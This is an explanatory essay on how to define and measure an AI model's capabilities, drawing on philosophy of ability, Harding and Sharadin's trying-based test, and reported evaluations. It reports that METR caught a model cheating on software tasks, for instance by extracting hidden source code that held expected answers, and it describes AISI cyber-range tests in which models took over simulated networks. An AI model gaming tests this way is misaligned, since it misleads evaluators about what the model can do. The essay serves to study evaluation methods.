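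People also ascribe abilities to things that don't try, such as asteroids and lifts. Mandelkern answers that when someone says a lift can carry three thousand pounds, the person loading it does the trying. If there is a 30% chance that the cable would snap under that weight, there is a 70% chance that the lift can carry it, as one would expect from the conditional analysis. He thinks "can" has a different sense in claims about asteroids and black holes, where it means that something is physically possible. What would count as trying is less obvious for a machine that carries out tasks by itself.

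### When a failure is evidence

If ability is even roughly a matter of what would happen if the agent tried, a failed trial counts against it only if the agent tried and nothing interfered. If she didn't try, the trial doesn't show what would have happened if she had. If something interfered, the failure may show nothing about her ability, just as a glass that stays intact in styrofoam may still be fragile. Everyday speech seems to reflect the first condition. In *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, Boylan and Schultheis argue that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night", in the sense that implies he lifted it, presupposes that he tried. Presuppositions usually survive negation, so "Luc wasn't able to lift the suitcase last night" should also suggest that he tried.

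A failed attempt to do something is mainly evidence against one way of doing it. In the lift with crossed wires, the passenger tried to reach the second floor by pressing 2 and arrived at the third. An observer might conclude that she couldn't reach the second floor, but another button would have taken her there.

Even when both conditions hold, a single failure may not show that the agent lacks the ability. The golfer who misses on a calm day tried, and nothing interfered. Her miss is some evidence that she putts worse than people thought, but only weak evidence if they have watched her hole hundreds of similar putts.

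It is often hard to tell whether the first condition holds. If Larry leaves the red sweets in the bowl, an observer cannot tell from this alone whether he has a phobia or is just not hungry. Offering him a large sum of money to take one would help, because he would probably accept if he were just not hungry.

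## A definition of machine capability based on trying

The conditional analysis can apply to a language model only if there is a way to tell when the model is trying. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) proposed that a model "tries" to do something when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing it. They use the word "try" only for convenience and leave open whether models are agents.

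### Turning an ability into a test

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A tester could show him vases and count a success whenever his verdict matches the known answer. This choice of cases and scoring rule is called an operationalisation of the ability, and each case is a query.

An operationalisation has construct validity if it measures the ability people want to know about. Success with Yuan dynasty vases would be evidence that Kevin can spot Ming forgeries only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough. A test is more likely to have construct validity if it appears to match the ability and its results agree with those of other tests of that ability but differ from those of tests of other abilities. The test should also resemble the intended use, so if a program will mostly classify reviews of romantic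 comedies, many of the test items should be such reviews.

A benchmark tests an ability in one fixed way, and what it measures can differ from the ability that matters in use. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update, because the scoring rule didn't allow for a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. They conclude that benchmarks can't be part of the definition of a capability. Most capabilities, such as organising a particular user's calendar, have no benchmark anyway.

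The tester also has to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the software that splits text into tokens and the rule for picking the next one. They admit that this choice is largely a convention, but it lets testers look at the scores as well as the text. Van Duijn and colleagues write that a model that cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different ways of completing the text.

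### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin first describe and reject a naive protocol. The tester picks one query and one set of background conditions, runs the model once, and concludes that the model has the ability if and only if it succeeds. Harding and Sharadin use the faults of this protocol to argue for three requirements.

The first is reliability. If Kevin sees only one vase, he may guess correctly. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given answer, but almost no claims about its abilities are true. An account of capability should therefore treat more reliable success as stronger evidence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a task. A task is within the model's stable capability if the probability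 is above δ, and effectively impossible for it if the probability is below a tiny ε. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies the same caution to failures. A model may fail a single item because of ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the answers, so the paper defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items.

The second requirement is to separate competence from performance. Kevin does not lose his skill when the lighting is bad, and a model's score can change with the prompt even though its parameters stay the same. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that a student who cheats can perform well without competence, while a knowledgeable student may fail because of anxiety. They think researchers who study language models nearly always guard against mistaking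 good performance for competence but neglect the risk of mistaking poor performance for incompetence.

These two requirements suggest a simple definition, that a model can do something if there are background conditions in which it does it reliably. Harding and Sharadin believe most people in machine learning implicitly accept this definition. But Kevin might reliably give the right verdicts because he has seen these particular vases before and memorised their labels, or because he is sorting them by condition and the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. The third requirement, non-coincidence, is that an account of capability should explain why such successes are not evidence of the ability and offer a way to detect them.

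### The definition and the test for trying

Harding and Sharadin meet the third requirement by adding a condition about trying:

A model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across queries whenever its output is best explained as directed at X.

A good explanation predicts what would happen if things were different, so the proposed test for trying is to change the input. An output is directed at X if it changes when the input is changed in a way that is relevant to X, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant to X. For addition, changing the numbers is relevant, while changing only the wording around them is irrelevant.

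Suppose a model correctly answers 57 to each of the three prompts below. Harding and Sharadin would expect only the first output to pass both parts of the test.

| Prompt | If 23 becomes 24 | If "+" becomes "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | Repeating a number |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | Some number from 50 to 60 | Probably a different number | Picking at random |

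The tester can also check the rival explanations. If the model is repeating a number in the second case, changing "output 57" to "output 61" should make it output 61.

An output can pass the test and still be wrong. A model that never carries would give 51 for 27 + 34. Its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it would count as trying to add and failing.

The test needs more care when there are only a few possible answers. If a model has to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, replacing one grammatical sentence with another should not change its answer, so the relevant changes are those that alter the correct answer.

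### Correct answers that mislead

Coincidental success is common in real tests. Harding and Sharadin describe a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that did well on benchmarks of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether some premises entail a conclusion. Three simple rules could largely explain BERT's scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, which fails on pairs such as "the dog chased the postman" and "the postman chased the dog". When McCoy and colleagues wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

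Memorised test sets cause a similar problem. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a set of questions about which of two things causes the other. GPT-4's correct answers were therefore poor evidence that it could work out causes in new cases.

Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) give an even simpler example in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*. They compressed a small language model so that most of its parameters could take only three values. The compressed model scored 65.7% on a test of grammaticality, 69.7% on recognising paraphrases and 62.7% on yes-or-no questions about a text. But on each test it gave every item the same label, so its score was the share of items for which that label was correct. It would fail the first part of Harding and Sharadin's test because no change to a sentence would change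 its answer.

Malik and colleagues credit a model with a capability only if it passes two statistical checks. Its accuracy must exceed both chance and the share of the most common label by at least two standard errors. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each label, must also exceed chance by two standard errors. A model that always answers "grammatical" gets all the grammatical sentences right and all the others wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance. These checks take little computation and catch constant answers, but they would not catch a model that had memorised the test.

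*Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations of AI need a theory of capability, describes a way to allow for such successes without judging each answer separately. It comes from educational testing and gives each item a slip rate *s* and a guess rate *g*:

Pr(correct) = 1 − *s* if the test-taker has all the skills the item requires, and *g* if not.

On the paraphrase test, a model with no relevant skill can have a guess rate of almost 0.7 by always giving the most common label, so a score of 70% does not show that a model has the skill. The guess rate is harder to find for a model that may have memorised some of the items.

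### The protocol in five steps

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a five-step protocol. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can add two-digit numbers.

1. She chooses an operationalisation and generates many queries, here 100 pairs of numbers with the exact sum as the only correct answer.
2. She chooses several sets of background conditions, such as three different prompts, and carries out the next two steps for each.
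3. She runs all 100 queries through the model.
4. She checks whether each output is directed at addition, using a test she fixed in advance, and discards the outputs that are not. With the first prompt she keeps 60.
5. She counts the successes among the outputs she kept. With the first prompt, 54 of the 60 are correct, or 90%. If she considers this reliable, she concludes that the model can add two-digit numbers, even if it did worse with the other prompts.

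An ordinary benchmark would also count the 40 discarded answers. If 8 of them happened to be correct, the model would score 62%. Both figures are valid, but the 62% is how often the model answers correctly, whether or not it tries, while the 90% is how often it succeeds when it tries. With this prompt, the model should try and succeed on 54% of queries, which is 90% of the 60% on which it tries.

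*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) supports distinguishing a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning systematic tendencies in its behaviour. It measures both and finds that including propensities improves predictions of performance. Harding and Sharadin likewise recommend reporting how often a model tries. They also use the distinction between trying and succeeding to explain why different prompts help. Putting solved examples in the prompt can make a model more likely to try the intended task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

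### A model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do by themselves, had to decide how to treat successes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved by cheating. It was measuring the model's time horizon on software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

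METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, while the highest estimate, 270 hours, is nearly seven full-time working weeks. That is far longer than any task in the test. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, but based this on long-term trends and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided.

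Counting the cheating as success would credit Sol with solving problems whose answers it had looked up, though finding the answers may show a different ability. Counting it as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Discarding the attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's fourth step, since a cheating attempt is best explained as an attempt to pass the test by another route. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

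Harding and Sharadin's account suggests looking for other background conditions in which the model tries to solve the tasks. METR thinks this might have some effect, because it believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

### How generous is "some conditions"?

The definition requires success in only *some* background conditions. This is meant to keep a capable model from being judged incapable because of a bad prompt, but it could also count a model as capable when the prompt supplies the answer. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function that turns a query into an input. Such a function could compute the sum itself and put it in the prompt for the model to repeat. The model's answers would then change with the numbers and all be correct.

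Their reply is that these conditions don't count because the model isn't trying to add in them. The tester can confirm this by changing the number in the prompt and keeping the question the same. A model that is adding should still give the correct sum, but this one will repeat the wrong number from the prompt. The reply works only if the tester thinks of the right change.

A prompt can also score well by luck. Suppose a model gets half of its sums right whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 20 prompts with ten new sums each. The chance that at least one prompt produces eight or more correct answers is about two in three. A tester who reported only the best prompt's score would probably overstate the model's reliability, so she should first test that prompt again on new sums.

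Later work often uses stricter conditions. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) adopt Harding and Sharadin's account and its three requirements to evaluate artificial systems for awareness, by which they mean the ability to use information to guide action. But they describe the account as requiring success under "appropriate" conditions, and look for consistent success across varied conditions. For example, a robot that can navigate should be able to do so in different lighting and with different obstacles. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by a model's average performance over a range of queries and prompts, which must be significantly above a baseline and robust to small changes in wording.

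Averaging over prompts keeps one lucky prompt from deciding the result, but it can underrate a model that needs a particular kind of prompt. Harding and Sharadin think this would make comparisons between models unfair. They recommend finding the best conditions for each model, because the same prompt can hinder one model more than another. For someone choosing a product, they suggest a narrower claim about what the model can do in the setting where people will use it, counting only the conditions that users can bring about there. If a product's filter blocks every harmful output, for instance, the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks that ability in the product.

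The word "some" also makes it hard to conclude that a model lacks an ability. In the fifth step, a model lacks the ability if it doesn't reliably succeed when it tries under any set of background conditions. But the tester has tried only a limited number of sets, and another might work. So, as on the original conditional analysis, a model can have an ability that nobody has seen it use.

### What the discarded answers can hide

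In the invented example, the tester discarded 40 of her 100 outputs, and the queries that produced them might have been the hardest. If the model had tried all 100 queries, it could have got anywhere from 54 to 94 right, assuming its 60 original attempts turned out the same way. The 90% figure applies only to the kinds of query on which the model tried.

The test for trying can also favour correct answers. Suppose a model adds erratically, so that each answer has a 50% chance of being right and its wrong answers vary widely. The tester asks each of 100 questions in two wordings and keeps the first answer only if the second matches. About 50 first answers will be right, and for about 25 of those the second answer will also be right. Wrong answers will hardly ever match. The tester will keep about 25 answers, nearly all of them correct, and may conclude that a model with a 50% success rate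 is almost perfectly reliable.

Harding and Sharadin anticipate part of this problem. They say the evidence is weaker when the tester has discarded more outputs, and advise caution if the model tries only on a narrow range of queries. In this example, the 75 discarded outputs should make the tester suspicious. But they give no rule for how many discarded outputs are too many, so a published result should at least include the number discarded.

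If "whenever it tries, it succeeds" is true of anything that never tries, the definition implies that UNIFORM, which never tries, can do everything. Harding and Sharadin clearly don't intend this, and the protocol avoids it in practice because a tester with no attempts has no successes to count. But they acknowledge a related difficulty. Suppose training ensured that a model would never try to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. People would probably say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Larry's case with the red sweets raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin doubt that the conditional has a definite truth value here, and add that they could adopt Mandelkern and colleagues' requirement that the action be practically available. For a language model, they would measure availability by the probability that it produces an output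 that counts as the action.

### Settling the best explanation

Behaviour does not always show which explanation is best. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. The test is also hard to apply to tasks such as translation, where any change to the input may be relevant. Testers often cannot check whether a model has memorised the questions, because its developer keeps the training data private. It is unclear how much testers must reword a question to rule out memorisation.

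A program could answer addition problems by looking up sums in a table. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so the table could contain them all. The program would pass the behavioural test for adding two-digit numbers, and Harding and Sharadin would probably accept that it has the ability. In their example, it would be fair to say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a model with a giant table of memorised sums is competent at addition, because it could not handle new cases. But a complete table leaves no new two-digit cases. The disagreement largely disappears if the tester says which ability she means, since the program can give the sum of any two two-digit numbers but can't add longer ones.

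When behaviour leaves the question open, Harding and Sharadin recommend looking inside the model and changing its internal states. Malik and colleagues used a simpler method. Before they changed their scoring method, their compressed model had answered "A" to 98.6% of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and scored 22.97%. The low score could have come from a problem with choosing letters rather than a lack of knowledge. To find out, they trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the correct answers from the model's internal states. It was right 43.76% of the time with the original model's states but only 26.68% with the compressed model's, when guessing would give 25%. The compressed model had probably lost much of the knowledge, though a simple classifier can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

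## The view that an ability is reliable success across possible situations

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a model to succeed reliably when it tries, but it doesn't specify how often the model must succeed or in which situations. Philosophers who analyse ability as a kind of possibility have worked on both questions. They start from the near-truism that a person can do something if it is possible for her to do it, and then try to say what kind of possibility this is.

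### Letting context choose the situations

The modal analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, has this form:

S can A if and only if S does A in some possible situation that meets condition C.

A possible situation is a way things could be, whether or not they are that way. The analysis needs condition C because almost anything happens in some possible situation. Mandelkern gives the example of a bird called Flo. If we consider only situations in which Flo has her actual body and surroundings, "Flo can fly" is false if she is a penguin and true if she is a swallow with nothing in her way.

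Theories that use this formula differ over C. The conditional analysis is restricted to the situation where S tries to A that is most like the actual one. Peter van Inwagen's version covers situations with the same past and the same laws of nature as ours. For David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer, C depends on the conversation. Suppose a thief has taken Jane's bicycle. If her friends are planning a ride for this afternoon, they hold the theft fixed, and it is true to say that Jane can't ride. It is true to say that she can if they are asking who ever learned to cycle, because they then hold only facts about Jane fixed. The same analysis therefore covers both specific and general ability.

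Some philosophers find it odd that Jane's abilities would depend on what other people are interested in. A defender can answer that nothing about Jane changes between the two conversations, and that "can" refers to different facts about her in each. Similarly, people who ask whether a chatbot can find today's exchange rate may mean the product with its web search working, or the product during an outage.

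### Kenny's darts and cards

In the 1970s Anthony Kenny argued that ability is not a kind of possibility at all, because it breaks two rules of logic that possibility obeys. One of the rules is that whatever actually happens is possible. Kenny's counterexample is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life. The modal analysis seems to credit him with the ability:

1. He hits the bull in the actual situation.
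2. The actual situation meets condition C, since it obviously has the same facts about his body and surroundings as itself.
3. So he hits the bull in some situation that meets C.
4. So he can hit the bull.

Kenny rejects the conclusion because the player could not repeat the feat. A defender of the modal analysis can reject step 2 by choosing a C that the actual situation sometimes fails to meet. Well-understood systems of logic allow this, so the darts example alone does not refute the analysis.

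The other rule is that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. Kenny imagines someone with a pack of cards, which we can suppose is face down. She can pick out, on request, a card that is either red or black. But she can't pick out a red card on request, and she can't pick out a black one on request. The modal analysis cannot allow this:

1. She can pick a card that is red or black, so there is a situation meeting C in which she does.
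2. In that situation the card has a particular colour.
3. If it is red, there is a situation meeting C in which she picks a red card, so she can pick a red card.
4. If it is black, she can pick a black card, for the same reason.
5. So she can do at least one of the two.

Changing C does not help, because the argument does not depend on what C is. The problem lies in appealing to a single situation, since any situation that makes "red or black" true also makes one of the colours true.

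Mark Brown's solution, published in 1988, was that S can A if and only if there is a suitable set of situations in all of which S does A. When Kenny's card-picker draws from a full pack, there are 52 situations, one for each card. She gets a red or black card in all 52, but a red card in only 26 and a black card in the other 26. She therefore has the ability to pick a card that is red or black, but lacks both the ability to pick a red card and the ability to pick a black one. The darts player is no longer a problem either, because he misses in most of the situations that his throw might lead to.

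Success in *every* situation is a demanding requirement, though. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, and on this version a single miss in the set would mean that she lacks the ability. Some recent accounts require only that the agent succeed reliably enough in situations close to the actual one.

### Jaster's success view

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, makes this idea the whole of the analysis. In a simplified version, her success view is:

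On this view, an agent S can do an action A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A.

Jaster observes that the conditional analysis developed in debates about free will and the modal analysis in logic and linguistics, with little exchange between them. Her view draws on both, since it considers many possible situations but counts only those in which the agent intends to act. On this view, a golfer who would hole 95 out of 100 putts of a certain kind can hole such putts even if she has just missed one. A darts player who would hit the bullseye once in a thousand throws doesn't have the ability to hit it, even if he has just done so.

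If Larry's phobia keeps him from intending to take a red sweet in any relevant situation, he has no success rate, because the rate is a proportion of the situations in which he intends to take one. The view therefore also has to require that the agent intends to act in some relevant situations, which Jaster calls an existential requirement. Larry fails this requirement if the relevant situations are ones in which he still has his phobia.

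Jaster also thinks that any account of ability must explain why abilities come in degrees, and that the older views cannot. A conditional is either true or false, and a suitable situation either exists or doesn't, but a proportion can be anything from 0 to 1. If one pianist would play a sonata without a mistake in 90% of the relevant situations and another in 60%, the first is better able to play it, even if both can.

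The success rate that counts as sufficient varies with the ability. Kenny wrote that he could not spell "seize", because he guessed and was right only half the time. A baseball player who gets a hit in three out of ten attempts is very good at hitting. For a time like Usain Bolt's world record, which even he hardly ever reached, the threshold must be tiny. This flexibility fits the way people talk, but it makes "can" imprecise without a number. Someone who says that a model can do a task, but doesn't say how often, can later lower the threshold to fit the test results.

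One person can also be more able than another in the sense that she can do harder things. A high jumper might nearly always clear 1.80 metres but only occasionally clear 2 metres. On the success view, these are different abilities with different success rates, so a full description of her jumping is a curve of success rate against height. An AI model's time horizon is one point on a similar curve, with task length in place of height.

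The word "relevant" also leaves much undecided. Jaster discusses the problem that there may be infinitely many relevant situations, in which case nobody can find the proportion by counting. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each kind of situation, as evaluators do when they choose the mix of easy and hard test items.

In one respect, the proportion is easier to estimate for a language model than for a person. A person who attempts something a hundred times gets tired or learns from her mistakes. A tester can start a model a hundred times from the same parameters and the same prompt, and the runs will differ only because of random choices in generating the text and small differences in the surroundings. She cannot test the model in every relevant situation, but she can test it in a sample of them.

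### Does one success show an ability?

Nearly everyone agrees that doing something once doesn't prove a general ability to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether it proves a specific ability, for example whether a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye at 3 p.m. was able to hit it then.

In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan describes a stranger who runs into the sea with a surfboard as a great wave rises. If he rides it to the shore, even people who thought him a fool must concede that he was able to ride that wave. Another argument is that "I can't hit the bullseye on this throw, but I will" sounds contradictory, which suggests that "cannot" implies "will not". In ordinary logic, that is equivalent to saying that whoever will do something can do it.

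But before the ride, "I can surf that wave" is a strong claim. It suggests that riding the wave is within the speaker's control, and a small chance of success doesn't make it true. Boylan gives the example of a poor darts player who never misses the board but often hits the bottom half when she aims for the top, and the top when she aims for the bottom. She knows she will hit one half or the other. If success implied ability, then either she can hit the top on this throw or she can hit the bottom on this throw, and neither seems true. If we divide the board into a million tiny regions, she will certainly hit one of them, so there would be a particular region that she can hit, which is an incredible claim for such a poor player to make.

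Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, proposes a solution based on Aristotle's example of a sea battle. Suppose a coin toss on Monday evening will decide whether there is a battle on Tuesday. On Monday afternoon, "there will be a battle" seems neither true nor false. If the battle happens, people readily say afterwards that it was going to happen. Boylan thinks "can" works in the same way because it concerns what *will* happen if the agent acts. Before a wild throw, "she can hit the top half" is neither true nor false. If she hits it, it becomes true to say that she was able to. "Cannot" still implies "will not", because "she can't" is true only if she would fail whatever she did.

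In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, Santorio also accepts that "cannot" implies "will not" but denies that success implies ability. On this account, "she is able to hit the target" takes for granted that if she hits it, some state of hers is enough to cause the hit in favourable conditions. An expert's intention to throw is enough if nobody pushes her and the wind stays calm, but a beginner also needs luck. The claim that she is unable to hit the target does not take this for granted, so the two claims are not simple opposites. Santorio suspects that Boylan's evidence about past successes partly reflects the grammar of the past tense. The account also covers things that are not agents, such as steel that is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons, so someone could apply it to a language model without deciding whether the model is an agent.

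Mandelkern keeps the principle that success implies ability and gives up the requirement of control. Susie, the small child at the dartboard, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. The natural estimate of the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 p.m. is 0.1%, but if ability required control, the chance would be zero, since everyone knows she has none. In all of Mandelkern's examples, someone is at least as likely to be able to do a thing as to try and succeed, which is what we should expect if success implies ability.

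He deals with Kenny's cards in the same way. The chance that the card-picker can draw a red card is 50%, and so is the chance that she can draw a black one. One of the two claims is true, but nobody should assert either, because neither is likely enough. This is less convincing for Boylan's million regions. The chance of hitting any given region is tiny, but the player is certain to hit some region. On Mandelkern's view, it should therefore be certain that there is a region she can hit, yet saying so still sounds like a boast.

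Much of the evidence on both sides is what sounds right to the philosophers involved, and they don't always agree. Santorio thinks both "Ava is able to win the lottery" and "Ava is unable to win the lottery" sound wrong. Mandelkern finds it natural to ask how likely it is that a woman with money for one of 1,000 tickets can win. He accepts two answers, probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1, for the same reason as with Jim's ten autopilot buttons.

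Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability allows both intuitions about flukes to be correct. A fluke shows simple ability, because any success does, but it does not show intentional ability.

Mandelkern doubts that "able" has a sense that requires control. If it did, he argues, "There's no chance that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye, but she might hit one" should have a sensible reading, and he can't find one. This is a good reason to doubt that the English word is ambiguous, but distinguishing control from the mere possibility of success can be useful even if it isn't. Someone who wants to bet on Susie's next hundred throws needs to know how much control she has, whatever "able" means. Control comes in degrees, and her success rate when she tries is a reasonable measure of it, as long as the successes don't come from memorisation or cheating.

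### Three successes in ten

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

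If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one doesn't affect another, then

Pr(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The chance that all ten attempts succeed is about 6 in a million. These figures support different claims about what the model can do:

| Figure | Claim about ability |
|---|---|
| One finished attempt | The model was able to take over this network on that occasion |
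| 3 of 10 attempts | It can take over this network, if success about a third of the time is enough |
| 6 of 10 attempts | The newer version can probably do so about as often as not, or more often |
| 97% over ten attempts | Someone who can run the model ten times can expect at least one takeover |

On the success view, whether 30% is enough depends on the purpose. A company testing its own defences with a single run could not rely on a model that usually fails to finish, but a criminal may need only one success and not care about the failed attempts.

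The 97% applies only to someone who can fail and still try again. AISI notes that its simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. In a real company, the staff might respond to a failed first attempt by closing the route that a second would have used. The person running the model must also be able to recognise a success. This is easy when the goal is control of a network, but ten different answers to one multiplication problem are not much use to someone who can't tell which is right.

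The calculation also assumes that results vary between attempts on the same network. If a model instead always succeeded against 30% of networks and always failed against the rest, its success rate over many networks would still be 30%, but ten attempts on one network would be no more likely to include a success than a single attempt. All ten attempts on The Last Ones were on the same simulated network, so they show how much results vary between runs on that network but give little information about other networks.

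An attacker using the model could be in the same position as Kenny's card-picker. If she runs it once against each of ten companies, with an independent 30% chance of success each time, she has a 97% chance of getting into at least one of them, but only a 30% chance of getting into any company she names in advance. She can reliably break into some company, but not into any particular one. That may be all the ability that matters to a criminal who wants money from anybody who will pay.

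The success rates are also uncertain with only ten attempts per version. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the true rate were 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about half, not 97%. The improvement between the two versions is uncertain too. If their 20 attempts were split at random into two groups of ten, the second group would get six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. AISI has other evidence that the newer version is better, since that version was the first model to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

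By the end of the year, the success rate on a harder test was much higher. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took control of the network in every run they completed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The 95% interval for that success rate is 74% to 100%, so it is reasonable to say without qualification that the model can take over this network under the conditions of the test.

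The "five hours" in Engadget's headline is the time of the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, so about half of the runs took that long or less. Saying "It can do it in five hours" is therefore like saying that Bolt can run his record time.

Reliable success on this network doesn't show what the models can do elsewhere. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. Help Net Security adds that a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, giving them a better starting position than the testers had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any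 well-defended organisation. In Jaster's terms, that claim covers a much wider range of situations than the test sampled.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is plausible for the test network, because better software around the models or a larger budget could improve their results. It is less clear for a company with a security team, because the test had no defenders and a faulty router, both of which made the models' task easier than it would be at such a company.

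## Arguments for and against taking a system's word

Asking a model whether it could take over the network would take seconds, while tests like AISI's simulated attacks take many hours and repeated runs. If the answer were good evidence, evaluators could skip a lot of testing and could also assess a model's ability at tasks that nobody can test.

### Believing people by default

People often take each other's word about abilities. A restaurant owner who asks a new waiter whether he can carry three plates may accept his answer without a test. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from what others tell us. Most philosophers agree that people gain knowledge this way, but they disagree about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker.

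The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main views on when we may believe what people tell us. Thomas Reid and his successors hold that we may believe it unless we have a reason to doubt it. Hume and his successors, such as Elizabeth Fricker, hold that we need positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Reid's side can cite the case of a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. She seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. An example from Jennifer Lackey can be used to support Hume's view. Someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens, who seem to have written in it, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but it would be irrational to believe it.

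On Reid's view, a model's "I can" would deserve belief until something counted against it. But the traveller's trust has some support, because she knows that people usually know their own streets and rarely gain anything by misdirecting a visitor. The waiter has probably carried plates before and remembers how it went, which gives his claim similar support. Much of our trust in people's claims about their abilities is trust in past trials that we didn't see. A model that has never multiplied two 12-digit numbers has no such trial to remember, and even one that has done so usually keeps no record of it from one conversation to the next.

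Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, gives a different reason for listening to a system's self-reports. We treat a person as an informant, whom we can challenge and correct, rather than as a mere source of information like a thermometer, which we check only for calibration. Petruzella argues that users already treat chatbots as informants about history or law, and need a principled reason to stop when the subject is the chatbot's inner states. He notes that people often take seriously statements such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

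A system's claims about its own abilities warrant more caution than its claims about facts found in many books, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings, because no book describes what a new model can do before anyone has tested it. A source can be reliable on one topic and poor on another, which is also Fricker's objection to asking whether testimony *in general* is reliable.

### Reports that suggest what to test

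A report can be useful even if nobody believes it. If a model's answer mentions an ability that its testers hadn't thought of, they can test for it. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, turned this idea into a procedure. One model, the "scientist", proposes tasks for another, the "subject", and the same model can play both parts. The procedure repeats these steps:

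1. The scientist receives a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers.
2. It checks its code for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how easily the subject solves the tasks.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. The program records a capability if it consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

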